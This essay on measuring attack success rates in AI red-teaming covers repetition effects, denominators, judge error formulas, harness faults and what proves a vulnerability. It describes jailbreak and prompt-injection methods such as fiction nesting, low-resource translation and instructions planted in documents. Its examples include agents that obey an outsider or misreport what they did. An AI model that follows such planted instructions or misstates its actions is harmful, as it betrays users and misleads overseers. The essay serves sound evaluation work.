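If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%, in 90 attempts and about 98% in 392. An author could therefore correctly report an attack success rate of 1%, 60% or 98% for the same attack on the same system, depending on the number of attempts.

Applying the formula to a published per-attempt rate gives the risk from a persistent attacker only if every goal has the same p. The three systems below each have an average per-attempt rate of 1%.

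| How success is spread over the goals | Per-attempt rate | Goals reached within 90 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt at every goal has a 1% chance | 1% | 60% |
| A tenth of the goals have a 10% chance per attempt, and the rest have none | 1% | 10% |
| One goal in 100 falls every time, and the rest never do | 1% | 1% |

Putting the average rate into the formula gives 60% for all three systems, which is right only for the first. Similarly, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that two attackers with similar success rates on a single try may need very different numbers of tries to reach, say, 90% of their goals. They propose reporting the number of tries needed, which they predict from a smaller test.

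Attempts are rarely independent either. Fifty copies of nearly the same message may all fail for the same reason, while an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, therefore treats single-attempt, multi-attempt and multi-turn success rates as different estimands. It recommends choosing the numbers of attempts before the test and reporting the success rate at each, because an author who sees the results first can pick the number of attempts that looks best.

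The result is a curve that plots the share of goals reached against the number of attempts. *Fair ASR* (2026) uses such curves to compare jailbreaks at the same number of calls to the target model. If an attack has only 20 prepared prompts, its curve goes flat after the twentieth, even if a twenty-first prompt would have succeeded.

The number of attempts can even change which attack appears better. Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception, which hides a request inside layers of fiction, with a method that repeatedly rewords the request. Against Vicuna 7B, another model from 2023, rewording had a success rate of 64% and DeepInception 32% when rewording could draw up to 25 responses per request and DeepInception only one. When each could draw up to five, rewording's rate was 16% and DeepInception's was 66%. The five-response limit also cut rewording from five separate searches to one,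 so the number of responses may not be the only cause of the reversal. Nguyen and colleagues also did not repeat the experiment to see how much the results vary.

Two attacks allowed the same number of attempts can still need different resources, since one may also require hours of computation or a helper model. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) observes that the usual per-goal rate counts an attack that succeeds on its first query the same as one that uses its whole allowance. The paper proposes a score that gives less credit for successes that took more steps. This helps to rank attacks, but a low score is harder to interpret because it could come from rare successes or from successes that took many steps. Nguyen and colleagues prefer to report success and resource use separately, which is the better choice for anyone deciding whether to deploy a system.

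### Which cases stay in the denominator

The denominator also depends on which cases the tester leaves out. In *HarnessSafe*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied delayed attacks, in which an attacker plants something in an agent's memory, tools or saved instructions that causes harm later, when the user asks for something innocent. They wrote 328 cases and ran them on several combinations of model and agent software. With Claude Haiku 4.5 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the attack succeeded in 81 of 328 cases, or 24.7%.

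They then tested which parts of the attack mattered by running four altered versions of each case, for example with the planted material deleted before the user's later request. They compared only the 279 cases that gave a usable result in all five versions. The full attack succeeded in 72 of these (25.8%), and no altered version succeeded in more than seven.

Zhang and colleagues call 24.7% (81 of 328) and 25.8% (72 of 279) different estimands and warn against swapping them. The first rate describes the whole benchmark. The second is the baseline for measuring each alteration's effect, and it covers only cases that were retained in all five versions. Subtracting an altered version's rate from 24.7% would mix the effect of the alteration with the effect of dropping 49 cases.

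Missing results can distort the rate more than this. Kimi Code, another coding agent, produced usable results in only 202 of the 328 cases, partly because it did not support some of the features under attack. The attack succeeded in 18 of those 202, so Zhang and colleagues report a rate of 8.9% and state that it covers 62% of the benchmark. Counting the other 126 cases as failed attacks would have lowered the rate to 5.5% and made Kimi Code look more resistant because of cases that produced no usable result.

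The same study shows why an attack success rate should be reported for a model together with the software it runs in. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 53 of 313 usable cases (17%) inside Claude Code and in 13 of 328 (4%) inside OpenAI's Codex CLI. The phrase "the attack success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol" omits the software, which may have changed the result fourfold. Zhang and colleagues expanded 79 designs into the 328 cases, so they do not treat the cases as independent samples. They also do not present the scores as an estimate of how common such attacks are in the world.

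### How often it works, and whether it ever works

Reflection, the company that developed the open-weight model Beam, hired the security firm Gray Swan to attack the model with Shade, an automated attacker that makes up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses "attack success rate" for the share of individual attempts that succeed, and "break/vulnerability rate" for the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds.

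In tests on cyberattacks, influence operations, general harmful content and indirect prompt injection, attempts rarely succeeded, but in most scenarios Shade still found at least one that worked. Reporting only the per-attempt rate would have made Beam look safe against an attacker who can keep trying. The repetition formula shows how both results can hold, since a 1% chance per attempt becomes 87% over 200 independent attempts. Shade's attempts are not independent, so this is only an illustration.

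Reflection also explains why its per-attempt rate is hard to interpret. Shade deliberately explores many approaches that turn out not to work, and each adds a failed attempt to the denominator. An attacker that made more failed attempts would produce a lower rate against the same model, even if it succeeded in just as many scenarios.

Elsewhere in the same report, "attack success rate" has another meaning. In Reflection's test of prompt injection, each of 949 episodes contained one fixed message that posed as the user, and Beam carried out the attacker's goal in 3.1% of them. Because each episode had one attempt, the rate is the same per attempt and per episode. Reflection states that this figure covers resistance to that one impersonation attack and not to attackers who adapt. Without that note, a reader could easily compare the 3.1% with Shade's rate, which has the same name and is for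 the same model, and think one of them was wrong.

### Whether it works again

Some attackers, such as those with a single chance to reach a target, need an attack that works every time. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) open their study of unstable success rates with an anecdote about a published method with a claimed 80% success rate against a recent commercial model. When they used a method of this kind on an open model, the prompt it produced worked in 5 of 10 tries. They conclude that published rates are inflated.

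The anecdote is weak evidence for that, because the two figures come from different models and measure different things, so both could be right. The 80% is a share of goals, and researchers usually count a goal as achieved if the search finds a prompt that works once. The 5 in 10 is how often one such prompt works again. If a prompt has a 50% chance of working on each independent try, it has a 99.9% chance of working at least once in 10 tries and a 0.1% chance of working all 10 times. An author could truthfully report any of these three figures for the same prompt.

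Their experiments tested four jailbreak methods and counted a prompt as successful only if the judge gave 10 harmful verdicts in a row. This lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with the usual single verdict. When they removed the randomness from the judge, the drop disappeared, so this part of the instability came from the scoring, not the attack.

Rerunning an attack with different random choices also moved the rate, by up to 20 points in most configurations and by 50 in one. With only 10 prompts, a single changed verdict moved the rate by 10 points. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same in these reruns, which suggests that it can hold despite a noisy judge or an unlucky run. But the reversal that Nguyen and colleagues found shows that the ranking may change with the number and arrangement of attempts. Monteuuis and colleagues want every paper to state how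 many consistent verdicts it required, both in finding the attack and in scoring it, and how much randomness the judge had.

### The case for treating it as a name

A working researcher might object that this takes the term too seriously, because "attack success rate" is just the field's conventional name for a fraction. People accept batting averages without a defined distribution of bowlers. Nguyen and colleagues report only the rates they observed, without claiming that the differences are statistically significant.

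The objection is correct for some uses. The term does no harm if an author prints the definition beside the number, gives the counts and draws no conclusion about other attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues would call this a descriptive statement, which they do not object to. They also accept that much red teaming aims to find examples of bad behaviour and needs no rate.

Chouldechova and colleagues list six quantities that jailbreak papers report as the attack success rate. More specific labels are also ambiguous. Some authors use "Top-1" for the share of goals that at least one attack achieves, while others use it for the success rate of the single best attack. Suppose one prompt template works on half of the goals and another works on the other half. The "Top-1" rate is 100% in the first sense and 50% in the second. If the author picks the best template using the same goals that produce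 the reported rate, the rate will tend to be too high, because that template came out best partly by luck on those goals.

Researchers also use these rates to argue that one system is safer than another, that a defence works or that a new attack beats the old ones. Each argument holds only if the fraction estimates something beyond the test. Batting averages can be compared because players in a league face much the same bowlers under the same rules, but jailbreak papers have no such shared conditions. An author who treats the rate as only a sample fraction must also give up these comparisons, and could then write "the judge marked 31 of 100 responses as successes", which gives the same information with less risk of being misread.

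### What an author needs before using the term

An author can reasonably call a figure an attack success rate if a reader could work out from the report what the figure estimates, and if the test could plausibly estimate it. These two requirements break down into six conditions, and the email pilot does poorly on them.

| Condition | Email pilot |
|---|---|
| The report names the model, the software around it and the settings. | The team could meet this from its logs. |
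| It states the attacker's access, knowledge and effort. | The attacker can plant text in a document. Nobody decided whether the attacker may try again or adapt. |
| It says which attacks the tested goals represent and how the team chose them. | The team wrote 12 scenarios from its own ideas. |
| The team fixed the number of attempts, the stopping rule and the way of combining attempts before it saw the results. | The team ran each scenario twice and had no rule for combining the runs. |
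| It defines success, and somebody has checked the judge. | Four of the six flags were wrong. |
| A stated rule covers failed, missing and excluded runs. | The 24 runs include four in which the attack never arrived. |

The third condition is the hardest to meet, and few published rates would meet it if it required a random sample of real attacks. Zhang and colleagues meet it more modestly, by treating the benchmark itself as the population and claiming nothing about attacks outside it. Their rate is useful because other teams can run the same fixed, published set of 328 cases. The email team could likewise report an attack success rate "on our 12 scenarios", but nobody else has those scenarios, and the other failures would remain.

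Even with the corrected count, the term is still ambiguous. Verified effects occurred in 10% of both the runs and the scenarios in which the attack arrived. If the agent had instead obeyed once in each of two scenarios, the per-run rate would still be 10%, but the per-scenario rate would be 20%, and the team never decided which rate it wanted. Running the same document twice is also a poor test of an attacker with two tries, who would probably change the wording after the first one failed.

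The team can still report what happened: "In 10 pilot scenarios, the planted text reached the agent. The agent followed it in one scenario, in both runs." To report an attack success rate, it would need a result more like this invented example: "We drew 150 tasks at random from a published set of document attacks. An outsider who could send up to five differently worded documents got the agent to complete 27 of the tasks (18%), and we confirmed each success from the agent's records." This wording is longer than "25% attack success rate", but readers can see what the 18% is a percentage of.

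## What counts as a successful attack

An attack success rate is calculated from a judge's verdicts, so any error in the verdicts affects the rate. In the email pilot, the judge wrongly flagged four runs, and in four others the planted text never reached the agent.

### Four events behind one word

A report that an attack "succeeded" can mean that the attack reached the system, that the system did not refuse, that the judge flagged the output, or that the harmful effect occurred. In practice, a later outcome on this list can occur without an earlier one.

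Suppose an email agent is summarizing a contract that contains an instruction to forward an invoice to an outsider. The agent might summarize the contract without mentioning the instruction, neither refusing nor causing harm. It might forward the invoice and then tell the user that it ignored a suspicious passage. Or it might write that it forwarded the invoice when the mail server had rejected the message, and a judge that reads only the agent's reply would wrongly conclude that the invoice was stolen.

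*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2026) tested the security settings of six coding agents. It scored attacks by checking changed files, database records and whatever reached the attacker, partly because an agent can refuse in words and still make the forbidden tool call.

*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for automated red-teaming products, applies the same standard. These products attack an application and grade their own attempts, but *GreyZone* counts a success only if a separate check of the application's records confirms it. In one scenario, the attacker tries to make a shopping agent email a customer's details to a seller, and the check searches the outgoing mail for that customer's real data.

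Their two case studies show why the agent's tone is a poor guide to whether an attack succeeded. In the first, a red-teaming product sent a coding agent ten messages to try to get a secret key. The agent refused some requests and complied with others, including one to test the key against a server, but the key never appeared in its replies. In the second, an agent at first refused to share a confidential memo, but released three protected values from it in the fifth round. A judge that looked only for cooperation or refusal could have got both cases wrong.

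When a chatbot has no tools, an attack can only produce text, so evaluators must decide how harmful that text has to be for the attack to count as successful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes compliance with a request from harmful consequences. In one of its examples, a model agrees to a request about making a bomb and then gives a recipe for a sauce. In another, a model asked for fake news writes a joke headline about a Tesla that runs on pizza. Neither model refuses, but their replies wouldn't help anyone do harm.

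Their own rule depends on how severe the request is. For hacking or weapons, they count steps towards the goal as a success even if the steps would not work. For fake news, they require text that could plausibly cause harm. Other researchers could reasonably choose a different rule, but few state the one they use. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, 66 of which use an attack success rate. Only five papers have their own definition of harmfulness, and 23 have none. Most of the others use a definition from earlier work or leave it to the model that did the judging.

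### How judge errors change the rate

Even when success is clearly defined, a judge makes mistakes, and their effect on the measured success rate is easy to calculate. Let α be the true success rate, the share of attempts that succeed according to a reference such as a careful review of the records. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes it flags as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures it flags as successes.

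Real successes make up a share α of all attempts, and the judge flags TPR of them, which contributes TPR × α to the reported rate. Failures make up the remaining 1 − α, and the judge flags FPR of those. Therefore

expected reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose 2% of attacks on a system succeed, and the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures. In 1,000 attempts, the judge flags 18 of the 20 successes and 49 of the 980 failures. The reported success rate is therefore 6.7% (67 flags in 1,000 attempts), more than three times the true rate, and 49 of the 67 flags (73%) are false.

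The judge in this example is fairly accurate, but most of its flags are false because failures outnumber successes 49 to 1. Wrongly flagging a small share of the failures produces more flags than correctly flagging nearly all of the successes. If no attack had worked, the report would still have shown a success rate of about 5%. When attacks succeed half the time, the same judge reports 47.5%, and only about 5% of its flags are false. Judge errors therefore matter most for systems that resist nearly every attack.

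An author who knows both error rates can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, the corrected success rate is (6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or 2%. In practice, the author has to estimate the error rates from a sample of checked labels. If somebody checks 100 failed attempts and the judge flagged five of them, the 95% Wilson interval for the false positive rate runs from about 2% to 11%. The corrected success rate is about 5% at the lower end of that interval and an impossible negative number at the upper end. A correction based on so few checks is no better than reading the flagged runs one by one.

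When one flagged response is enough to count a goal as reached, each additional attempt gives the judge another chance to count a failure as a success. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false positive rate and independent errors would count about 39.5% of goals as reached even if all 50 attempts at each goal failed.

### Eight judges and one set of answers

Wan and colleagues measured such errors on real outputs. They ran two attacks on two of Meta's Llama models and gave the same responses to eight judges taken from the papers they had reviewed. One of the attacks was Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which adds a string of odd characters. The first author also labelled all 1,040 responses to that attack and counted 48 successes, or 4.6%. The results below compare five of the eight judges with those labels.

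| Judge | Successes flagged (of 48) | Failures flagged (of 992) | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 45 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation, a content filter | 13 | 45 | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o with written criteria and a yes-or-no verdict | 39 | 8 | 4.5% |

OpenAI Moderation missed 35 of the 48 successes, and 45 of its 58 flags were false. These errors nearly cancelled each other out, so its rate of 5.6% was only one percentage point above the rate from the human labels. A team that validates a judge has to compare the labels response by response, because comparing the totals would not reveal such errors.

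Overall agreement would not reveal it either. OpenAI Moderation agreed with the human labels on 92% of the responses, but a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed on 95%. The eight judges unanimously rejected 918 responses and unanimously accepted 10. They split on the remaining 112, which contained 39 of the 48 successes, so they agreed mainly on the cases that were easy to reject.

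Judge errors also affected the comparison between the two models. The human labels put the success rate at 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, a difference that could easily be chance. OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%, which makes Llama 3 look clearly more vulnerable. The filter sees only the response, without the request, and it flagged dozens of Llama 3's refusals, mostly because they mentioned bombs or weapons. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, which makes Llama 3 look safer, because it missed most of Llama 3's successes, nearly all of them fake news, fake reviews and other misinformation. (The second difference was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.)

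The threshold for success can matter as much as the choice of judge. One of the GPT-4o judges scored harm from 1 to 5. For the same judgments, the attack success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or higher counted as successes and 1.3% when only a score of 5 did.

Every judge still rated the second attack, which suppresses refusal inside the model itself, 58 to 91 percentage points above the first. An imperfect judge is good enough to support a claim about a gap that large, but not a claim that a system's attack success rate fell from 5% to 3%. The "missed" and "false" labels in this study also depend on a single annotator, whose judgments Wan and colleagues treat as a reference point, not as the truth.

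### An attack that fools the judge

Some attacks produce the kind of output that a particular judge misjudges. Nguyen and colleagues found an extreme case when they tried eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B). They used the same 50 harmful requests for each model, giving 150 cases per attack.

They scored the results in three ways. A keyword search counted a response as a successful attack if it contained none of the listed refusal phrases. A classifier, trained on human preferences between pairs of answers, scored responses for risk. A larger language model, Qwen3 30B, used written criteria to judge whether each response refused, how specific it was and how convincing it was.

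One attack translates the request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, languages in which language models have seen little text, and translates the answers back into English. It ranked first of the eight attacks under the keyword search and last under the model judge.

| Attack | Keyword search | Classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 144 of 150 (96.0%) | 94 of 150 (62.7%) | 4 of 150 (2.7%) |
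| DeepInception (layers of fiction) | 99 of 150 (66.0%) | 0 of 150 | 56 of 150 (37.3%) |
| Persuasive rewording | 93 of 150 (62.0%) | 10 of 150 (6.7%) | 79 of 150 (52.7%) |

They then read 50 of Vicuna's answers to the translated requests, one for each request. In 31 of them, the model only translated the request back into English. The keyword search counts such an answer as a success because it contains no refusal, but it gives an attacker only the original question.

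For DeepInception, the model judge found 56 successes and the classifier found none, so the model judge is not consistently stricter than the other methods. The three methods define success differently and make different mistakes, so a disagreement between them does not show which one is wrong.

As before, nobody had validated the model judge against human labels, and the researchers claim no statistical significance. The judge, Qwen3 30B, was also not fully independent, because it helped run some of the attacks it scored. For example, it wrote the persuasive rewordings and then gave that attack the highest average score of the eight.

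The true rate for the translation attack may therefore differ from 2.7%. But the evidence against 96% does not depend on the model judge. The keyword search had counted all 50 requests as successes, but at most 19 of the 50 Vicuna answers that the researchers read could have been real answers.

### When the judge comes with the software

A team that uses a vulnerability scanner, a program that supplies both the attacks and the scoring, may never choose a judge. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, a widely used open-source scanner whose built-in judges mostly match words or patterns. They ran 25 categories of attack on three models, collected about 23,000 responses, and had both Garak's judges and a language model, Grok 4.1, score them.

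Grok and the built-in judges disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six of them. In the "Misleading" category they disagreed on 97%, so replacing the judge would change the verdict on nearly every response.

Erez and colleagues used a third model, GPT-5.2, as the reference to find out which judge was right more often. Across the 22 categories, the built-in judges agreed with it 72% of the time and Grok 89%. GPT-5.2 agreed with the first author's labels on 93% of the 200 responses they compared.

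The 72% and 89% are therefore rates of agreement with another language model. Two language models may share some mistakes, which would exaggerate the improvement. The built-in judges also did better than Grok in four of the 22 categories, so a team should check its judge on the kinds of attack it plans to report rather than assume a language model is always better.

### A harness that lost its attacks

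A judge's accuracy doesn't matter if the attack never reached its target. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited an unnamed benchmark for indirect prompt injection and found four faults that did not stop the software from producing a believable percentage.

The first fault was that the harness planted the attacker's text only if a scenario's "data source" field exactly matched one of four phrases. Otherwise, it planted nothing and gave no warning. As a result, 39 of the 43 attacks never reached the agent, but the harness still ran those scenarios and counted them as attack trials.

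The second fault was that the judge recorded a successful attack whenever the agent used a tool the attacker wanted it to use, without checking what the agent did with it. Suppose a user asks an agent to look up suppliers in a database, and an attacker plants an instruction to retrieve their bank details from the same database. Both tasks need the database tool, so the judge would record a successful attack even if the agent ignored the planted instruction and did only what the user asked.

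Shaw measured the effect by scoring the same 258 recorded runs twice. Scoring by tool name alone counted 56 runs as successful attacks (21.7%). Scoring by tool name and arguments, the details the agent passes to the tool, counted 3 (1.2%). The first method caught all three real successes (a true positive rate of 100%), but it also flagged 53 of the 255 failures (a false positive rate of 21%). As a result, 95% of its flags were false. Putting these two rates into the formula for judge error gives the reported 21.7%.

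The 258 runs come from 43 attacks, each tried in six combinations of model and defence. They show that the tool-name rule was badly wrong for these runs, but the eighteen-fold difference will vary between benchmarks, because the rule's error depends on how often the user's task and the attacker's task need the same tool. In a benchmark where they never do, the two methods might agree almost completely.

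The third fault was that the harness recorded a legitimate task as blocked by the defence when the task had actually failed because a file was missing from the test environment. It even reported blocked tasks when no defence was running. The fourth fault was that the harness saved only overall percentages. This hid the other three faults, because nobody could look up what had happened in a particular run.

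Shaw then built a new harness and tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model on which the old harness had measured an attack success rate of 62.8%. With the new harness, none of the 43 attacks succeeded. The model read the planted text in 41 of them and completed the user's task 72% of the time, so inaction does not explain the result.

The fall from 62.8% to zero came from new runs, whereas the comparison between 21.7% and 1.2% used the same runs twice. The old harness kept no records that could be rescored, so nobody can tell how much of the fall came from delivering different attacks and how much from better scoring. Shaw concludes only that the reported weakness does not appear in a valid test, and warns against concluding that the model is safe. The attacks were fixed in advance and did not adapt to the defences.

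This is an audit of one benchmark by one independent researcher, who also wrote the replacement harness. It shows that these faults can produce a publishable number, but not how many other benchmarks have them. Shaw calls searching other benchmarks for the same faults the most valuable next step.

The stricter scoring checks arguments, which reduces false flags but can also cause the judge to miss real harm that the author did not foresee. For example, a condition that looks for an email to the attacker's address will miss an agent that copies the bank details into a file that outsiders can open. Zhou and colleagues accept the same limitation in their checks, which detect specified violations and not every possible security failure.

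### Checks before the first run

Shaw's new harness refuses to start if a scenario cannot measure what it is supposed to measure. Each scenario gives the exact place where the attack belongs, such as a particular file, email or database column, along with the files and data that the user's task needs. Before any run, the software looks for four problems:

- The place for the planted text does not exist.
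- The condition for success names a tool or database column that does not exist, so no attack could ever count as successful.
- The planted text is somewhere that the user's task would never lead the agent.
- The test environment lacks something that the user's task requires.

Any of these would otherwise produce a run with no successful attack, which looks like resistance.

Shaw also gives each model 10 simple tasks to confirm that it can use tools. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B failed all 10 because it wrote ordinary text where the software required tool calls. It could not email a stolen file, so it would get a perfect security score even if it did not resist the attack. Shaw therefore reports its security as unmeasurable. Gemma 4 12B passed all 10, although an earlier evaluation had concluded that it could not use tools properly.

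A team can test its judge by writing two dummy agents, one that always carries out the planted instruction and one that does only the user's task. The judge should flag every run of the first and no run of the second. The tool-name rule would have failed this test in the first scenario where the planted instruction and the user's task used the same tool.

Checks before a run cannot guarantee that the agent will read the attack. Even in Shaw's corrected test, Llama 3.1 8B never opened the planted text in two of the 43 scenarios, so the harness must also record what the agent read, which tools it called and with what arguments, and what changed as a result.

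### Runs without a clear result

Some runs end without showing whether the attack would have worked. Zhou and colleagues say that a delivery failure or a timeout is not evidence that the agent resisted, and they record failed runs separately from completed ones. How to count such a run depends on how far it got.

| What the records show | How to count the run |
|---|---|
| The harness never planted the attack. | Leave it out of the rate, report the number of such runs, then repair and rerun. |
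| The product's own filter removed the attack before the agent saw it. | Count it as a failed attack on the product, but not as evidence about the model. |
| The agent never opened the document with the attack. | Keep it in a rate for the whole product, and leave it out of a rate for agents that read the attack. |
| The run timed out after the harmful effect. | Count it as a success. |
| The run timed out after the agent read the attack but before any effect. | Count it as unknown. |
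| The records are missing, or the judge gave no verdict. | Count it as unknown. |

Zhu and colleagues record unknown verdicts but leave them out of the denominator. This is reasonable when they are few and unrelated to the attack. But if a successful attack tends to crash the agent or delete its logs, the unknown runs will include a higher share of successes than the rest, and leaving them out will make the system look safer than it is.

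An author can show how much unknown results could matter by reporting the lowest and highest possible success rates. Suppose 100 runs include 10 successes, 70 failures and 20 unknown results. Leaving out the unknown results gives 10 of 80, or 12.5%. The rate over all 100 runs could be as low as 10%, if every unknown attack failed, or as high as 30%, if every one worked. If this range is too wide to be useful, the team needs to improve its records before doing more runs.

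When an agent refuses to start, the attack fails, but that result may not mean much. Zhu and colleagues tested a setting that marks a software project as untrusted, which limits what the project's files can make a coding agent do. With the setting on, the attack success rate across five agents fell from 75.3% to 40.3%, but one of the five, Gemini CLI, refused to start in all 40 of its runs. Among the other four, the rate fell from 75.8% to 50.4%.

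Both results are correct. The attacks on Gemini CLI failed, but so did every legitimate task, so the failed attacks don't show that the agent can resist them. Zhu and colleagues report the rate with and without Gemini CLI, along with how much legitimate work each agent completed, which lets readers distinguish resistance to attacks from a general failure to complete tasks.

### Rescoring the email pilot

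For the email pilot, these rules first exclude the four runs in which the harness never delivered the planted text, which raises the flag rate from 6 of 24 (25%) to 6 of 20 (30%). They then remove the four false flags from the count, which lowers the rate to 2 of 20 (10%). The two errors had partly offset each other in the original 25%, much as OpenAI Moderation's errors did.

The judge wrongly flagged 4 of the 18 runs in which the attack arrived and failed, a false positive rate of 22%. It caught both real successes. With these values, the formula gives 100% × 10% + 22% × 90%, or 30%, which matches the 6 of 20 runs the judge flagged. The team should not use these error rates to correct later results, though, because the four false flags came from two scenarios and the two successes came from one.

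The false flags have the same cause as those in Shaw's audit. A better rule would flag a run only if the agent sent the invoice to the address in the planted text. A check before the run would also have found the two scenarios with missing attacks in time for the team to repair them.

A keyword search for refusals such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" would have been worse. An agent that ignores a planted instruction and summarizes the contract does not need to write either phrase. If no such phrase appeared in any of the 20 runs, the search would have reported a success rate of 100%, even though 18 of the attacks failed.

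The reviewer in this case read the records of every run, including the 14 in which the attack arrived and the judge flagged nothing. Checking only the flagged runs can lower a success count but never raise it, because the reviewer would not see any successes the judge missed. In a larger test, missed successes could outnumber confirmed ones. If a judge flags 60 of 1,000 runs and a reviewer confirms 15 of them, missed successes in 2% of the other 940 runs would add about 19 more. A team that cannot read all 940 should read a random sample of them as well as the 60 flagged runs.

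## Vulnerability: when one example is enough

After the corrections, the email team still has one scenario in which the agent obeyed an outsider in both runs. Suppose it was the contract with a planted instruction to forward an invoice to an outside address. One case is far too little to estimate an attack success rate, but it may be enough to call the agent vulnerable.

### Weakness, vulnerability, exploit, incident

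Computer security has separate words for several things that AI reports tend to call vulnerabilities.

| Term | Meaning | Email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Undesired output | The system does something its owner does not want, with or without an attacker. | The agent summarizes the wrong clause of a contract. |
| Weakness | A kind of flaw that could help an attacker | The model receives the user's instructions and the document as one body of text. |
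| Vulnerability | A weakness in a stated system that an attacker under a stated threat model can exploit | An outsider who sends a contract can make this agent forward an invoice. |
| Exploit | The input or procedure that takes advantage of the vulnerability | The planted paragraph |
| Incident | An event in which the damage happens outside a test | A fraudster obtains a real firm's invoice. |

The CVE programme gives public identifiers to vulnerabilities in particular products. AVID's *Database*, a public collection of AI system failures, includes many entries with CVE numbers. One is titled "Missing Authorization in lunary-ai/lunary". Missing authorization is a weakness common to many programs, and its occurrence in this product is a vulnerability that somebody can repair. Another entry describes a prompt injection that makes the Cursor coding agent write files. Its title gives the effect,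 the product and the attacker's route, which is most of what a reader needs.

These terms are less settled for AI models. The glossary by Vassilev and colleagues defines "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" but not "vulnerability", although it uses the word to define red teaming. They don't cover flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy, so they would exclude the wrongly summarized clause. AVID describes the definition of an AI vulnerability as still evolving and uses a working definition.

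### Existence and comparison

One genuine case is enough to prove an existence claim, such as "This agent can be made to forward an invoice to a stranger", however many other attacks failed. No single case can prove a comparative claim such as "Agent A is more vulnerable than agent B".

Authors often switch between the two senses of vulnerability without noticing. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) sets out to measure the "residual vulnerability" of two models, using the fraction of harmful goals that attackers can reach at all. Vulnerability here is a quantity, so everything that applies to attack success rates applies to it too.

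*The Illusion of Evaluation* (Palia, Gully and Brooks, 2026), a position paper from Microsoft, separates finding a failure from measuring how common it is. A verified example shows that a failure is possible and can justify a repair, but it doesn't show how often the failure will happen. An attack success rate needs a representative sample, and a claim about frequency also needs an account of how often users face the attack. A comparison needs matched conditions.

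Suppose the email team tries its 10 working scenarios on a second agent, which resists them all. The first agent obeyed in one scenario and the second in none. The team has proved the existence claim about the first agent but learned almost nothing about which agent is weaker, because if both were equally likely to obey, a single success would come from the first agent half the time.

Larger samples do not fix a comparison in which the attacker had better chances against one system. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that attacks on an undefended model succeeded 74% of the time, and 75% when a prompt primed the model to refuse. This does not show that the prompt makes the model more vulnerable, because the difference is well within the uncertainty (the interval around 74% runs from 69% to 79%) and the attacks on the defended model started from the results of the undefended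 run and searched further. A guard model, a separate model that screens for harmful content, cut the rate to 3%, and this result is more convincing because the attacker had the same head start.

### What one case has to establish

An existence claim needs only one case, but a good deal has to be true of that case.

The team has to confirm from records that the effect occurred. For email, Palia and colleagues would check the message's content, recipient and delivery. A plan to send the invoice would not be enough. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which concerns AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, treats an evaluation of candidate plans as evidence only about planning if the plans are not carried out.

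The attack must also have caused the effect, since an agent might forward an invoice because it misunderstood the user. One way to check is to rerun the scenario without the planted text. Suppose the agent forwards the invoice in five runs with the text and in none of five runs without it. If the text made no difference, the chance that all five forwards would fall in the runs with the text is 1 in 252, because there are 252 ways to choose five runs out of 10. A single run can also show that the attack caused the effect if the agent forwards the invoice to a made-up address that appears only in the planted text, because the agent could hardly have found that address anywhere else. The pilot's four runs without planted text cannot replace the reruns, because they used other documents.

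A vulnerability claim also depends on which system failed. Xin, Chen and colleagues say in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* that earlier jailbreak evaluations covered only the models and neglected the rest of the deployed system, which typically includes content filters. Getting past a filter is not enough either, because, as *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* points out, the prompt still has to elicit something harmful. Finding one attack that beats the bare model and another that passes the filter does not show that any single attack does both.

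The email team's two verified effects occurred with the filter off, and the same attack failed when the team switched the filter on. The pilot can therefore show a vulnerability in the agent without its filter. If the company sells the agent only with the filter, the pilot has not shown that the product is vulnerable.

For one example to be enough, the attacker must have used only the access in the threat model. Vassilev and colleagues use "resource control" for the ability to control something outside the model that the model reads, and an outsider who sends a contract has that control over one document. If the tester also edited the agent's standing instructions, the success shows what a much stronger attacker can do. Extra knowledge is easier to overlook than extra access. For example, the people who built the agent may write an attack that uses the internal name of its forwarding tool,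 which an outsider may not know. The team can repeat the attack without the name or state that the attacker knows it.

Finally, the effect must break a stated policy. Whether the agent had permission depends on who the user is, what the user asked for and what the rules allow. If the user wrote "do whatever the contract asks", the agent might be obeying the user when it forwards the invoice. The email team could settle this beforehand with a rule such as "The agent sends documents outside the company only when the user asks it to." The policy does not have to concern serious harm. If the rule covered all outgoing mail, an agent that sent a stranger a harmless greeting on an outsider's instructions would break it. That would be a low-severity vulnerability, and a claim that the same route could be used to steal the payroll would need its own test.

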